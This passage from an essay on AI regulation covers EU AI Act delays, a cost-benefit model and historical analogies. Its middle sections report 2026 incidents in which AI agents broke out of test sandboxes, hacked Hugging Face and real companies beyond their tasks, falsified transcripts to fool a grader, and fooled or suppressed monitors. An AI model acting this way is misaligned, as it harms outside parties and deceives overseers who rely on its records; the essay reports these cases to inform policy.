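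The Act states these requirements broadly and leaves the detail to technical standards. A firm that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. Without a standard, each firm must decide for itself what level of accuracy is sufficient, and risks a fine if the regulator disagrees. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the Commission asked the two European standards bodies for these standards in May 2023. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then a revised one in August 2025. Several member states were also late in setting up authorities to enforce the law.

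The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed uses were due to apply. It postponed those duties to 2 December 2027, and the duties for products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers cited delays to standards and authorities, and said that keeping the old date risked a significant increase in costs. The Council of member states also presented the change as a step towards "a more competitive European Union", as quoted in EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. The separate duties on general-purpose models kept their own timetable. By October 2026 one standard, on quality management, had been published, and the rest were unfinished.

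The amendment also narrowed the law. An AI component used only for convenience or better performance no longer counts as performing a "safety function", one of the criteria that can make a system high-risk. Lawmakers moved AI in machinery to the industry's own safety law and postponed duties that were based largely on forecasts. In the same statute, they banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, because these tools had spread since 2024 and were already hurting people.

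The episode counts against Easterbrook's premise that a mistake persists, since the EU corrected this one before it took effect. But the correction came at the last moment, so firms that had prepared on time bore costs that their slower competitors avoided. The sixteen-month postponement can also exempt some products for years. If a high-risk system was on sale before the new date, the firm can generally keep selling it, including identical new units, without meeting the duties, as long as its design does not change significantly.

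### Four causes

These laws went wrong for different reasons, and the remedies differ accordingly.

| Case | Main cause of the cost | Would an expiry date have helped? | Would a narrower scope have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotive Acts | Wrong target: rules for heavy engines applied to light cars | Only if it fell after light cars appeared | Yes: a weight limit, as Parliament adopted in 1896 |
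| Mobile telephones | Protection of incumbents, through a system that required permission for every new use | Yes, if little-used television channels had returned to the pool | Yes: a power to prevent interference, without a power to choose the service |
| GDPR and apps | Compliance cost | Not much, because many of the costs came at the start | Probably: lighter duties for small apps that collect little data |
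| AI Act, high-risk duties | Missing standards | No: the duties had not begun | Partly: a start with the uses for which standards were ready |

These categories are rough. Lobbying helped shape the Locomotive Acts, and compliance cost was one reason for postponing the AI duties. The GDPR's costs may also have protected larger firms, because paying for a data protection officer or lawyer takes up a much larger share of a one-person developer's revenue.

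Narrower rules would have helped in more of these cases than expiry dates. Parliament reconsidered the locomotive rules in 1878, but it was still thinking of traction engines. A review held too early leaves the old rule in place, and it is hard to choose the date when nobody knows how fast the technology will change. Limiting the rules to heavy vehicles would have worked without anyone predicting the petrol engine. However, a dangerous product may fall just outside a narrow rule.

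### What this implies for e

In the earlier inequality, e is the chance that an early rule works, and K is the rule's cost. The mobile telephone and the GDPR are mainly evidence about K, though people who cite these cases usually treat them as evidence that e is low. The GDPR did make apps somewhat less intrusive, but its critics say the cost was too high. The AI Act's high-risk duties are the clearest case of a low e, because a rule can't prevent harm if nobody can apply it when it takes effect.

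Suppose an early rule works only if it targets the right thing, firms can find out what it requires, and lobbying does not distort it. If each condition has a 90 per cent chance of holding, e is about 0.73. With the figures used earlier, acting now required an e of at least 0.8, so even this fairly competent government should wait. If it finishes the standards before setting the date, e rises to 0.81, just above the threshold. If it instead halves K by regulating fewer products while still covering the dangerous ones, the required e falls to 0.4. A government can therefore strengthen the case for acting early considerably by redesigning the rule, without learning anything new about the danger.

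The four cases cannot show how often early rules fail, because people remember these cases for having gone badly. They suggest that the cost of a mistaken rule depends heavily on how long it lasts. In the example at the start of this section, a ten-year expiry date would cut the cost of the mistaken ban from $30 billion to $10 billion, about the same as that of the tolerated abuse. The same expiry date would also end a good rule after ten years.

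## Whether frontier AI would give warning, and whether its harms could be undone

The laws in the last section are mostly evidence about K and e. The rest of the inequality depends on the danger itself, through s, the chance that serious harm comes before a warning has led to a rule, and L, the size of the loss. Nobody can measure s or L for frontier AI, but four questions narrow them down. The first two are whether the danger would show itself early and whether there would be time to respond, and their answers determine s. The third, whether anyone could undo the harm, has a large effect on L. The fourth, whether whoever caused the harm could pay for it, affects how hard a developer will try to prevent the loss.

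A warning has value only if a rule follows in time. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 10 per cent chance of causing serious harm if nobody regulates it, and an 80 per cent chance of giving a warning first. If it gives a warning, the government has an even chance of getting a rule into force before the harm. The government would prevent 40 per cent of such harms, so s is 0.06. With the earlier figures and an early rule that has an even chance of working, the left side of the inequality is 30, below the threshold of 40, so the government should wait. If the chance of responding in time falls to one in five, s rises to 0.084 and the left side to 42, so the government should act at once, even though the technology is just as likely to give a warning.

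The answers depend on the kind of harm. In the table, a model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop.

| Harm | Would it show early? | Time to respond? | Could anyone undo it? | Could the developer pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and bias | Fraud, yes; bias, only to someone who can compare many decisions | Usually | Mostly | Yes, if victims can trace the cause |
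| Large cyberattacks | Probably, through smaller attacks and test incidents | Months | Partly: owners can rebuild systems but not recall stolen data | Only up to a point |
| Biological misuse | In laboratory tests, yes; in the world, perhaps not before an outbreak | Very little | No | No |
| Released model weights | Often only after release | None after release | No | Seldom, since the harm passes through strangers |
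| Loss of control | So far, yes, but the signs may fade | Unknown | Only while operators control the computers | Not for the worst cases |

### Agents that broke out of a test

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. The benchmark, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that works through many steps on a computer by itself) a program with a known flaw, which the agent must use to retrieve hidden data called a flag. Some tasks were impossible because the flaw could not be exploited. Each agent ran in a sandbox, a virtual computer with no internet connection and no link to other agents. But the agents could install software from a server inside OpenAI, and some found that they could use the server to leave messages for one another.

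OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the records. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

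The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but the benchmark's published paper suggested that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. Hundreds of agents then looked for ways to fool the grader, and broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack gained them nothing. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had already spent some hours on the message board when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined in.

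Some agents also tampered with the record of what they had done. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined showed one command when the computer had run another. All the examples the investigators noticed were small tests. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated grader, not people, but people rely on the same transcripts to find out what happened.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI and left much of the reading to AI tools they describe as often unreliable. Their remit covered only 26 June to 13 July, and OpenAI could redact what they published. They admit they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

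Warning signs appeared weeks before the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent left the first message on 12 May, during training, and a team inside the company noticed messages and forbidden internet access later that month. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents using the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic knocked out the server, security staff closed a known loophole and rebuilt the server, which incidentally wiped the message board. The leaders who handled that incident did not know what the board was or why it mattered, and by 8 July the agents had built another.

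The agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July and took a limited amount of private data. OpenAI discovered what they had been doing only after another alert on 19 July. By then, the agents also had administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The company therefore took about eight weeks to recognize a warning that was already in its records.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found four incidents of its own. It announced three on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. In September it added the fourth and analysed the first three in detail. In each case Anthropic had told Claude that a hacking exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open.

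Claude Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident, published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. A third model stopped as soon as it identified the systems as real, but it usually carried on when researchers re-ran it from earlier points in the exercise.

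Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had concealed its actions or worked with other agents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in August, in which the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. The institute had deliberately given the model internet access.

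### Why these were near misses

A near miss reveals a danger without causing the full harm. In both companies' tests, AI agents broke into other people's systems without being told to, and gained enough access to do serious damage. The damage was limited largely because the agents were pursuing test scores. The same access would have let them destroy data or steal money, and OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face until it was over.

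Like the rescue of Long-Term Capital Management, these events can be read accurately in two ways. The reassuring reading is that the losses were small and both companies published what they had found. By Anthropic's account, its models kept to the exercises they had been set, although some of OpenAI's agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and worked for the group instead. Some of the causes were also ordinary engineering failures. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. The other reading is that the companies took a long time to understand what had happened.

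Anthropic changed its explanation of the incidents in about six weeks. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because Claude's written reasoning kept referring to a simulation. An official who closed the case then would have recorded a configuration error. In September Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Researchers had re-run the model with stronger signs that the systems were real, and its behaviour barely changed until the evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic regretted having relied on what Claude said it believed.

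The search also shows how easily a warning can go unnoticed. Anthropic's fourth incident happened in January 2026, but the company found it only after coming across overlooked transcripts in August. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. That is reassuring about the number of incidents, but a government waiting for evidence in the first half of the year would have seen none, because the only record was in Anthropic's files. Derivatives regulators were in the same position in 1998.

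### Foreseeing what a model can do

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* that AI progress is smooth enough for developers to see dangers coming. In their plan for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches highly skilled people at most mental work), they assume "approximate continuity", meaning that general abilities improve fairly smoothly as developers put in more computing power, data and research effort.

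Their evidence is reasonably good. Historians of technology have found few large jumps in anything that many people were already working hard to improve, partly because progress then comes from many small advances, and a breakthrough in one part leaves the others as bottlenecks. Scores on broad tests of language models are also fairly predictable. Forecasts for models trained with ten times as much computing power have been off by at most about 20 percentage points. A model's skill at a narrow task sometimes improves suddenly, but seldom from guessing to near-perfect performance in one step. Developers can therefore extrapolate, and build tests and safeguards before they need them.

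This is a strong argument against the fear that an all-powerful model will suddenly appear after a harmless one, but it is less reassuring for a government that intends to wait. Shah and colleagues make no claim about calendar time, because AI may take over much of the research and speed up the inputs. Even at the recent pace, the forecasts cover only a short period. The computing power behind the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and 2024, so a tenfold increase took about 20 months. The shortest total delay in the earlier table, from first warning to working rule, was five years.

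The argument also concerns models' abilities, whereas the surprise of 2026 was their behavior. Anthropic already knew that Claude could break into computers, because the exercises tested that ability. Its checks before release did not reveal that a model would attack real companies while describing them in its reasoning as simulated. The DeepMind researchers expect users to discover abilities that a developer has missed, but OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, and nobody outside the company was using it.

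The researchers don't recommend waiting either. They limit their plan to severe risks because "we cannot wait to observe them happening in the wild". They call this problem an "evidence dilemma", which the next section covers.

For biological misuse, tests may be the only warning. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covers more than 30 advanced models. MLex's summary, *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025), reports that models far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, and that the testers could get round the safeguards on every model they tried. Answering questions well is not enough to cause an outbreak, because a person who wants to make a pathogen still needs materials, equipment and practical skill. But the next piece of evidence after the tests could be an outbreak. A government could act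 on the test results under the identification version of the waiting rule, while the harm version would require it to wait until people fell ill.

Fraud and bias are at the other extreme, because they produce many small harms before they add up to a large one. Victims of fraud usually notice that their money has gone, but they may find it harder to spot the trick beforehand. *Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, reports that American adults could pick out AI-generated images from early versions of one popular tool about 71 per cent of the time, but only 54 per cent of the time for models released since 2025, little better than guessing. Bias is less visible, because a rejected job applicant sees one decision, and only somebody with the records of thousands of applicants can tell whether the software treats one group worse. A duty to keep and share those records would make bias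 in hiring software easier to detect, as Born's questions might have done for the risks in swaps.

Warnings about loss of control depend on people being able to see what agents are doing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving agent are weakening, some faster than they had expected. One of Anthropic's incidents shows how this can happen. The company later checked its monitors against the incidents and found that its live blocking systems would have reliably caught them. But a monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the worst case, because Mythos 5's talk of a simulation persuaded the monitor too.

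The agents at OpenAI altered transcripts to improve a score. An agent that altered them to avoid its operators' attention would leave investigators much less to find. The 2026 incidents are therefore good evidence that loss of control can give warning, but weak evidence that it always will.

### How much can change in nine months

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had been doubling about every nine months since 2024. Congress passed the Radio Act ten months after the Zenith ruling, enough time for about one doubling at that pace. Twelve years passed between Brooksley Born's concept release in May 1998 and the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, enough for sixteen doublings, which would multiply the quarterly total by about 65,000.

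This is an illustration, not a forecast. Epoch AI puts the growth at about 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. It sees some signs of further slowing, though these are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips. Sixteen more doublings at the present rate would require chip factories and power stations on an implausible scale, and ability does not increase in proportion to computing power. But chips also determine how many agents can run at once, and Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year. The break-in at Hugging Face depended on having many agents. METR judged that together they had reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

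A more direct measure of the time available is the lag between an ability first appearing in a closed model, which only its developer can run, and appearing in a model anyone can download. For hacking, Epoch AI estimates a lag of six to seven months. The AI Security Institute estimates four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

Suppose a test in January shows that a new closed model can carry out a dangerous kind of cyberattack, and officials accept the result at once. They would have until about July to bring a rule on released models into force. The drug law of 1938 took eight months to go from accepted proof to a working rule, and radio frequency regulation took eleven. Those were the two fastest cases in the table, and each law had a single clear task. The Steamboat Act of 1838 passed in ten weeks but did not work.

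The lag is an average across benchmarks, and a released model may match a closed one on tests without matching it in practice. Defenders also use those months to repair software, often with the same models. Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed American adults in June and September 2026 and detected no increase in the share who had experienced a cyber incident. Surveys three months apart could easily miss a slow trend, and they do not measure the risk of a single attack on a power grid. But the result suggests that the more common kinds of cybercrime leave time for an ordinary response.

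Companies can move faster than legislatures. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on the day it recognised the problem, disclosed its role two days later, and then quarantined the model and delayed some of its training. A developer that discovers a danger in its own closed model can respond within days if it understands the warning and wants to act.

### What nobody can take back

OpenAI could quarantine the model because its weights had never left the company. When a developer publishes weights, anyone can copy them, run them on a private computer and train them further, which can remove the safeguards. The developer cannot recall the copies, monitor their use or correct a fault in them. If it later learns that the model can help someone make a pathogen, it can only warn people. The developer loses the same control if the weights are stolen.

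The learning models in the earlier section on arithmetic don't cover this case well. Gans's second kind of regulator, who cannot reverse deployment, comes closest. The limited trial that Guerreiro and his co-authors propose is impossible with published weights, because the developer can't restrict them to a small group or withdraw them. A developer could sell access to the model from its own computers for a year, watch how people use it, and then decide whether to publish. It can still publish later, just as the planner with the dam can still build later. This is the most direct application of option value to AI, and it is a reason to make the technology wait.

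Holding weights back has drawbacks. Independent researchers learn a lot from models whose weights they can examine, and hospitals or small firms may want to run a model themselves rather than send private data to a large AI company. Released models also compete with closed ones, which matters in an industry that one or a few firms may come to dominate. And one developer's restraint achieves little if another publishes a similar model within a few months, as the narrowing lag suggests it will. The delay works only if most of the leading developers, who are spread across several countries, accept it.

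The harm from a permanent release would depend on how the world's defences change afterwards. A model that is good at finding flaws in today's software becomes less dangerous as people fix those flaws, so the harm fades somewhat like the pollutant in Pindyck's example. Defences against a new pathogen improve more slowly, because a vaccine takes months at best to develop and longer to distribute, and the knowledge used to make the pathogen remains available. The case for holding back weights is therefore much stronger for models with dangerous biological skills than for models that are merely good at writing code.

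It is easier to tell which of the other harms can be undone. Banks can return stolen money, and an employer can stop using biased software and compensate the applicants it rejected, although it cannot restore the years they spent in worse jobs. After a cyberattack, companies can rebuild damaged computers from backups, but they cannot retrieve private records from whoever copied them. Deaths caused by an outage of a hospital's systems are also irreversible.

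Loss of control lies somewhere in between. Operators can end an episode, as OpenAI did in July, as long as they can switch off the computers the agents run on. That becomes harder if the agents control the shutdown system, and administrator access to a research cluster is a step toward that control. If agents copied a model's weights to computers elsewhere, the result would be much the same as publishing them.

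### Liability and the limits of a firm's assets

Supporters of waiting can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that a company that causes harm can face lawsuits even without new rules, and that the prospect of paying should make it careful. In a 1984 article comparing liability with safety regulation, Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, identified four considerations that affect when this reasoning holds. Firms usually know more about their own activities than a regulator does, which favours liability. Liability also costs less to administer, because courts act only when harm happens, while inspectors must visit every firm. Regulation has the advantage where injured people may never sue, and where a firm could not pay for all the harm it might cause.

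Liability can give a company too little reason to prevent accidents whose damage exceeds its assets, because others bear the rest of the loss. Suppose an AI company has $50 billion in assets and each year runs a 1 per cent risk of an accident that would cost the public $1 trillion. A precaution costing $1 billion a year would halve the risk, saving the public an average of $5 billion a year. But the company can lose no more than its $50 billion, so the precaution would save it only $250 million a year on average, and on these figures it would not buy it. The company would need at least $200 billion at stake for the threat of liability to justify the expense.

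The leading AI companies have plenty of money to cover the harm from most frauds and discrimination cases, and from an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. But no company could pay a noticeable fraction of the cost of a pandemic like Covid-19, which the economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers (the Treasury official who asked for proof in 1998) estimated in 2020 would cost the United States about $16 trillion. The government also rescued AIG when its failure threatened others, which suggests that a large enough firm may not lose everything it has.

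The firm in Shavell's model responds only to money. Real managers also fear prison, disgrace and, in the worst cases, their own deaths, so they may take more care than his model predicts. But his point about injured people who never sue applies to some of the ordinary harms. Few rejected applicants will know that software treated them unfairly, and a person who commits a crime with downloaded model weights may be untraceable or have no money.

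His best argument for liability, that the firm knows more than the regulator, also looks weaker for frontier AI than for a factory. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic had far more information than any government, but for weeks or months neither understood it. Liability cannot make a company take precautions against something it has not noticed, although it gives the company a reason to look.

California is now testing what liability can do before a catastrophe. Fifteen states demanded answers from OpenAI in August (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the company in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI became a "public nuisance" under state law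 by misleading the public about safety and knowingly developing advanced models without necessary safeguards. He also relies on California's ban on unfair business practices. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July.

Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. Neither remedy depends on how much Hugging Face lost, which may not have been much. An order to change would aim to prevent future harm, as an ex ante rule does, except that a judge would write it for one company. This partly avoids Shavell's problem, because the state does not have to wait for a loss that OpenAI could never repay, though it does have to persuade a court that a near miss justifies these remedies.

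The case will depend partly on what OpenAI should have known. In Huo (2026), *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, the attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", and the alert on 27 June and the messages in May support his claim. The complaint also cites the company's October report that agents working inside it had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. OpenAI can answer that its staff investigated what they saw, and that other companies' models broke out of tests in the same year. But if every laboratory missed the danger, that weakens the argument for leaving precautions to them.

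*California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI officials admitted to more than 80 losses of control during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents they knew about. The complaint also says the company answered subpoenas in the investigation with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the attorney general's office.

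If they are true, a state with subpoena powers still could not find out how often the danger had appeared. A trial may force the company to hand over more, but slowly. The American search case against Google took 46 months from filing to the first ruling. A case against OpenAI that took as long would produce a ruling in about September 2030.

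## How much evidence to demand before regulating AI

Most governments deciding whether to regulate AI know even less about the leading developers than California does, and California at least has subpoena powers. People on all sides argue about how much evidence to require, but who has to produce it matters at least as much.

### Proof first

*We need to avoid a 'ready, fire, aim!' approach to AI regulation* (Melugin, 2023) made the plainest case for demanding strong evidence. Jessica Melugin, of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, called it "imperative to prove actual market failure before regulating". She argued that officials cannot foresee every problem, and that only trial and error in the market will show which uses of AI succeed and which need regulating. She also argued that early rules could prevent medical advances that would save lives, and that hostile countries would not slow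 down too. In her view, the 435 federal agencies probably have enough authority between them to handle whatever problems arise.

Because predictions would not meet this standard, it requires waiting at least until harm has been demonstrated. Trial and error is a good way to find out whether a chatbot gives bad legal advice, because the errors are small and correctable, but a bad way to find out whether a model helps people make pathogens. Melugin thought existential threats were not yet an immediate concern and that "assumedly, we'll have learned more about safeguards" by the time they were. That will happen only if people study safeguards in the meantime.

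The Competitive Enterprise Institute's policy agenda, *Free to Prosper*, calls for Congress to act where existing laws "are demonstrated to come up short". The International Center for Law & Economics, a think tank, likewise wants regulation to "correct demonstrated market failures", and defends waiting because it has option value.

In *Is There a Federal AI Framework?*, Huddleston (2026) of the Cato Institute takes a milder view. She would presume that people are free to use a general-purpose technology, and would address specific concerns, such as cybersecurity, with narrow rules. She does not ask for proof of market failure, so a well-founded forecast might satisfy her. Her main argument is that nobody in 1996 could have predicted where the internet was going. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, her colleague Londono (2026) also favours a light-touch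 law that addresses core concerns. Elsewhere, Londono warns against rigid rules that could smother AI "before its benefits are fully understood". Taken literally, that would rule out rigid rules permanently, because nobody fully understands the benefits of a technology that changes every few months.

*How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar et al., 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, rejects government review before release because the United States could lose its lead if a release were delayed by even a month. In terms of the earlier model, he is claiming that K is large, and his objection would hold even if the danger were proven. He also objected to a proposed national regulator in a call with President Trump in August 2026, according to an unnamed official cited in The News International's *Zuckerberg secretly pushed back on Trump's AI regulator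 plan* (2026). He did not ask Trump to drop the plan, but wanted appointees who shared the president's light-touch approach.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more careful case for patience. Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024) argues that no one can usefully estimate the chance of an AI catastrophe, because there are no past cases to check the estimate against. In a 2025 essay, they argued that AI will spread over decades because people and organisations have to change how they work before they can make much use of it. Similarly, factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors. Slow adoption would give society time to adapt, so they prefer resilience to restrictions on models. By resilience they mean measures that limit damage whatever its cause. For example, a company that makes DNA to order can screen its customers whether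 or not they have used a chatbot.

The argument for waiting is strongest for harms that grow with use, such as job losses. Even for these, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have taken up AI faster than they took up the personal computer. However, opening a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one. Slow adoption gives no protection against a danger that arises inside a laboratory, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

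### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* is the best-known statement of what it calls the evidence dilemma, which is close to Collingridge's dilemma. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects arrives slowly. A government that acts early may entrench rules that do not work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. More than 100 experts worked on the report, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs, and more than 30 countries and international bodies nominated its advisers.

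Bengio and colleagues trace the difficulty to four sources. Scientists cannot reliably predict how a model will behave, and some models can now tell a test from real use. Developers know things about their products that outsiders do not. Markets give developers too little reason to prevent some harms. Governments take years to pass laws about systems that improve from month to month.

The point about markets bears on Melugin's test. When someone uses an AI system to make a sexual image of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the developer does not. Bengio and colleagues call this a typical market failure. They also point out that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival. Under the identification version of the waiting rule, officials can already name a market failure in AI. The remaining dispute is about how much harm that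 failure will do and whether a rule would help.

The report makes no policy recommendations, and it soon became dated. Using evidence published before December 2025, it judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed for loss of control, which it defined as having no clear path to regaining control. Five months after it appeared, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. OpenAI stopped them, so the attack did not meet the report's definition, but a government relying on the report would have had little idea that such an episode was close. The *Preliminary Report* of the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, put more weight on the risk of waiting. It warned that by the time the evidence is clear, "it may be too late to act ...".

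One response to the dilemma is to require more evidence for rules that would do more damage if mistaken. Seventeen academics, including Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University, took this position in 2024. They wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy" and a blueprint matching possible findings to possible responses.

The earlier inequality supports demanding more evidence for costlier AI rules, rather than applying one standard to all AI regulation. Suppose, as before, that an early rule has an even chance of working, s is 0.05 and L is 1,000. A rule that costs 10 is then worth adopting now only if the chance that the technology is dangerous exceeds about 29 per cent. For a rule that costs 1 and works as often, the threshold is about 4 per cent.

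### What counts as evidence

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. He said the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science", and asked three scholars to advise him. The resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), took a broader view of evidence than the veto implied. It counts observed harm, but also computer models, simulations, tests that try to make a system misbehave, and comparisons with earlier technologies. For example, people can know that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without seeing one explode.

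The nuclear example is too easy because the prediction rests on settled physics. Predictions about AI have no comparable basis, and Bommasani and colleagues admit that the science of testing AI is immature. They therefore accept many kinds of evidence, but that immaturity is also a reason to trust each kind less. In one test they cite, OpenAI's o1 model tried to disable a monitoring system in 5 per cent of cases after researchers led it to expect a shutdown. A staged test like this shows that a model can behave this way, but not how often it would in practice.

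Such tests still proved more informative than the lack of real incidents. The California Report also describes models that tried to hack their environment to win at chess. The following year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test. An official who had waited for observed harm would have dismissed the chess result because it happened in a lab.

An advocate can abuse historical comparison by choosing which cases to cite. The California Report uses six. Weak security in the early internet, tobacco and fossil fuels illustrate the harm of acting late, while pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts illustrate regulation that worked. None is a case in which rules held back something useful, as happened with the Locomotive Acts and the mobile telephone. The report concedes something to those who favor waiting by advising policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the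 danger AI adds to what people could already do with tools such as search engines.

### What the tobacco and oil companies knew

The strongest reason to be suspicious of demands for proof is that some industries have made them in bad faith. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) print three quotations with the topics removed and invite readers to guess who was speaking. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about smoking in 1965, another is from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and the third is from members of Congress who opposed California's AI bill in 2024. All three are about acting on insufficient evidence, and they are hard to tell apart.

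Tobacco companies asked for more evidence that smoking was dangerous when they already had it. In 1954 an American Cancer Society study found that smokers had a death rate 52 per cent higher than non-smokers. That year the manufacturers paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty, while research they funded privately confirmed the danger. One executive said, "Doubt is our product." The companies also supported organisations that would call for more studies.

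The Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964, and the first federal rule, a one-line warning on cigarette packs, followed in 1966. Tobacco companies had lobbied to keep the warning that short, and fought proposals such as a South Dakota bill to require a skull and crossbones. The federal rule then overrode stronger state efforts. Lawsuits eventually made the companies' documents public, and in 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 states and territories for an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years.

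In 1968 researchers working for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures, melting ice caps and higher seas. Exxon's scientists later made projections of global warming, most of which proved accurate. In 1980 an adviser warned an institute task force that climate change could bring world economic growth "to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that played down the risk and misrepresented what scientists thought.

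These companies could easily call for more proof, and doing so sounded responsible. They could also keep calling for it indefinitely, because science always leaves some questions open. Each year of delay gave them another year of sales, while other people bore most of the harm. S. J. Green, a former research chief at British American Tobacco, later called the demand for scientific proof "a formula for inaction and delay".

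The parallel between tobacco and AI fails in an important respect. Bommasani and colleagues say they are not suggesting that AI companies share the tobacco companies' motives, and several AI companies now ask for regulation. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic wants an agency with power to block dangerous releases, and that Microsoft has argued for licensing since 2023. Google proposes an industry-funded body, supervised by government, to which developers would certify their models. OpenAI would expand the federal government's existing testing centre, but does not say whether the centre should be able to stop a release. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in September 2026, criticises the leading companies for admitting to catastrophic risks and racing ahead anyway. The tobacco companies of the 1950s did not admit that their products were dangerous.

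Tobacco companies hid what they knew about the dangers of smoking, whereas in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic took weeks or months to understand their own records. Opening AI companies' files would therefore not settle the question of AI's dangers the way opening tobacco companies' files did for smoking.

The comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels still partly holds. A company can ask for regulation without accepting a strict rule, and the tobacco companies benefited from a mild one. Some smaller AI companies have objected to the leading companies' proposals, and licensing can protect existing licence holders, as it did in American radio. But hindsight also skews the comparison, since tobacco and fossil fuels became famous examples because the warnings about them were right. Many people have asked for proof in good faith, and some of them were right to wait.

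A better test of sincerity is to ask people who want more evidence what would change their minds. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, argued during the debate over SB 1047 that, ideally, nobody will ever see proof that AI can cause a catastrophe, because the proof would be the catastrophe. People who want policy based on evidence should therefore say which findings short of that would justify acting. Anyone who refuses may only want to prevent regulation.

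### A bar that nobody can reach

Demanding strong evidence of harm before regulating becomes circular when the evidence is in companies' files and only a regulation can make the companies open them. Brooksley Born faced this problem in 1998, when officials asked her to show that rules on derivatives were needed, though only reporting rules could have revealed the need.

Voluntary disclosure does not supply the missing evidence. The California Report cites a 2024 index that scored major developers on how much they published. On average they got 34 per cent for information about training data, 31 per cent for how they reduce risks, and 15 per cent for their models' effects after release, which is the information that anyone demanding proof of actual harm would need. Casper and colleagues give the example of Bing Chat, the Microsoft assistant that threatened some of its users in February 2023.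 Microsoft fixed the problem but never published an account of how it happened.

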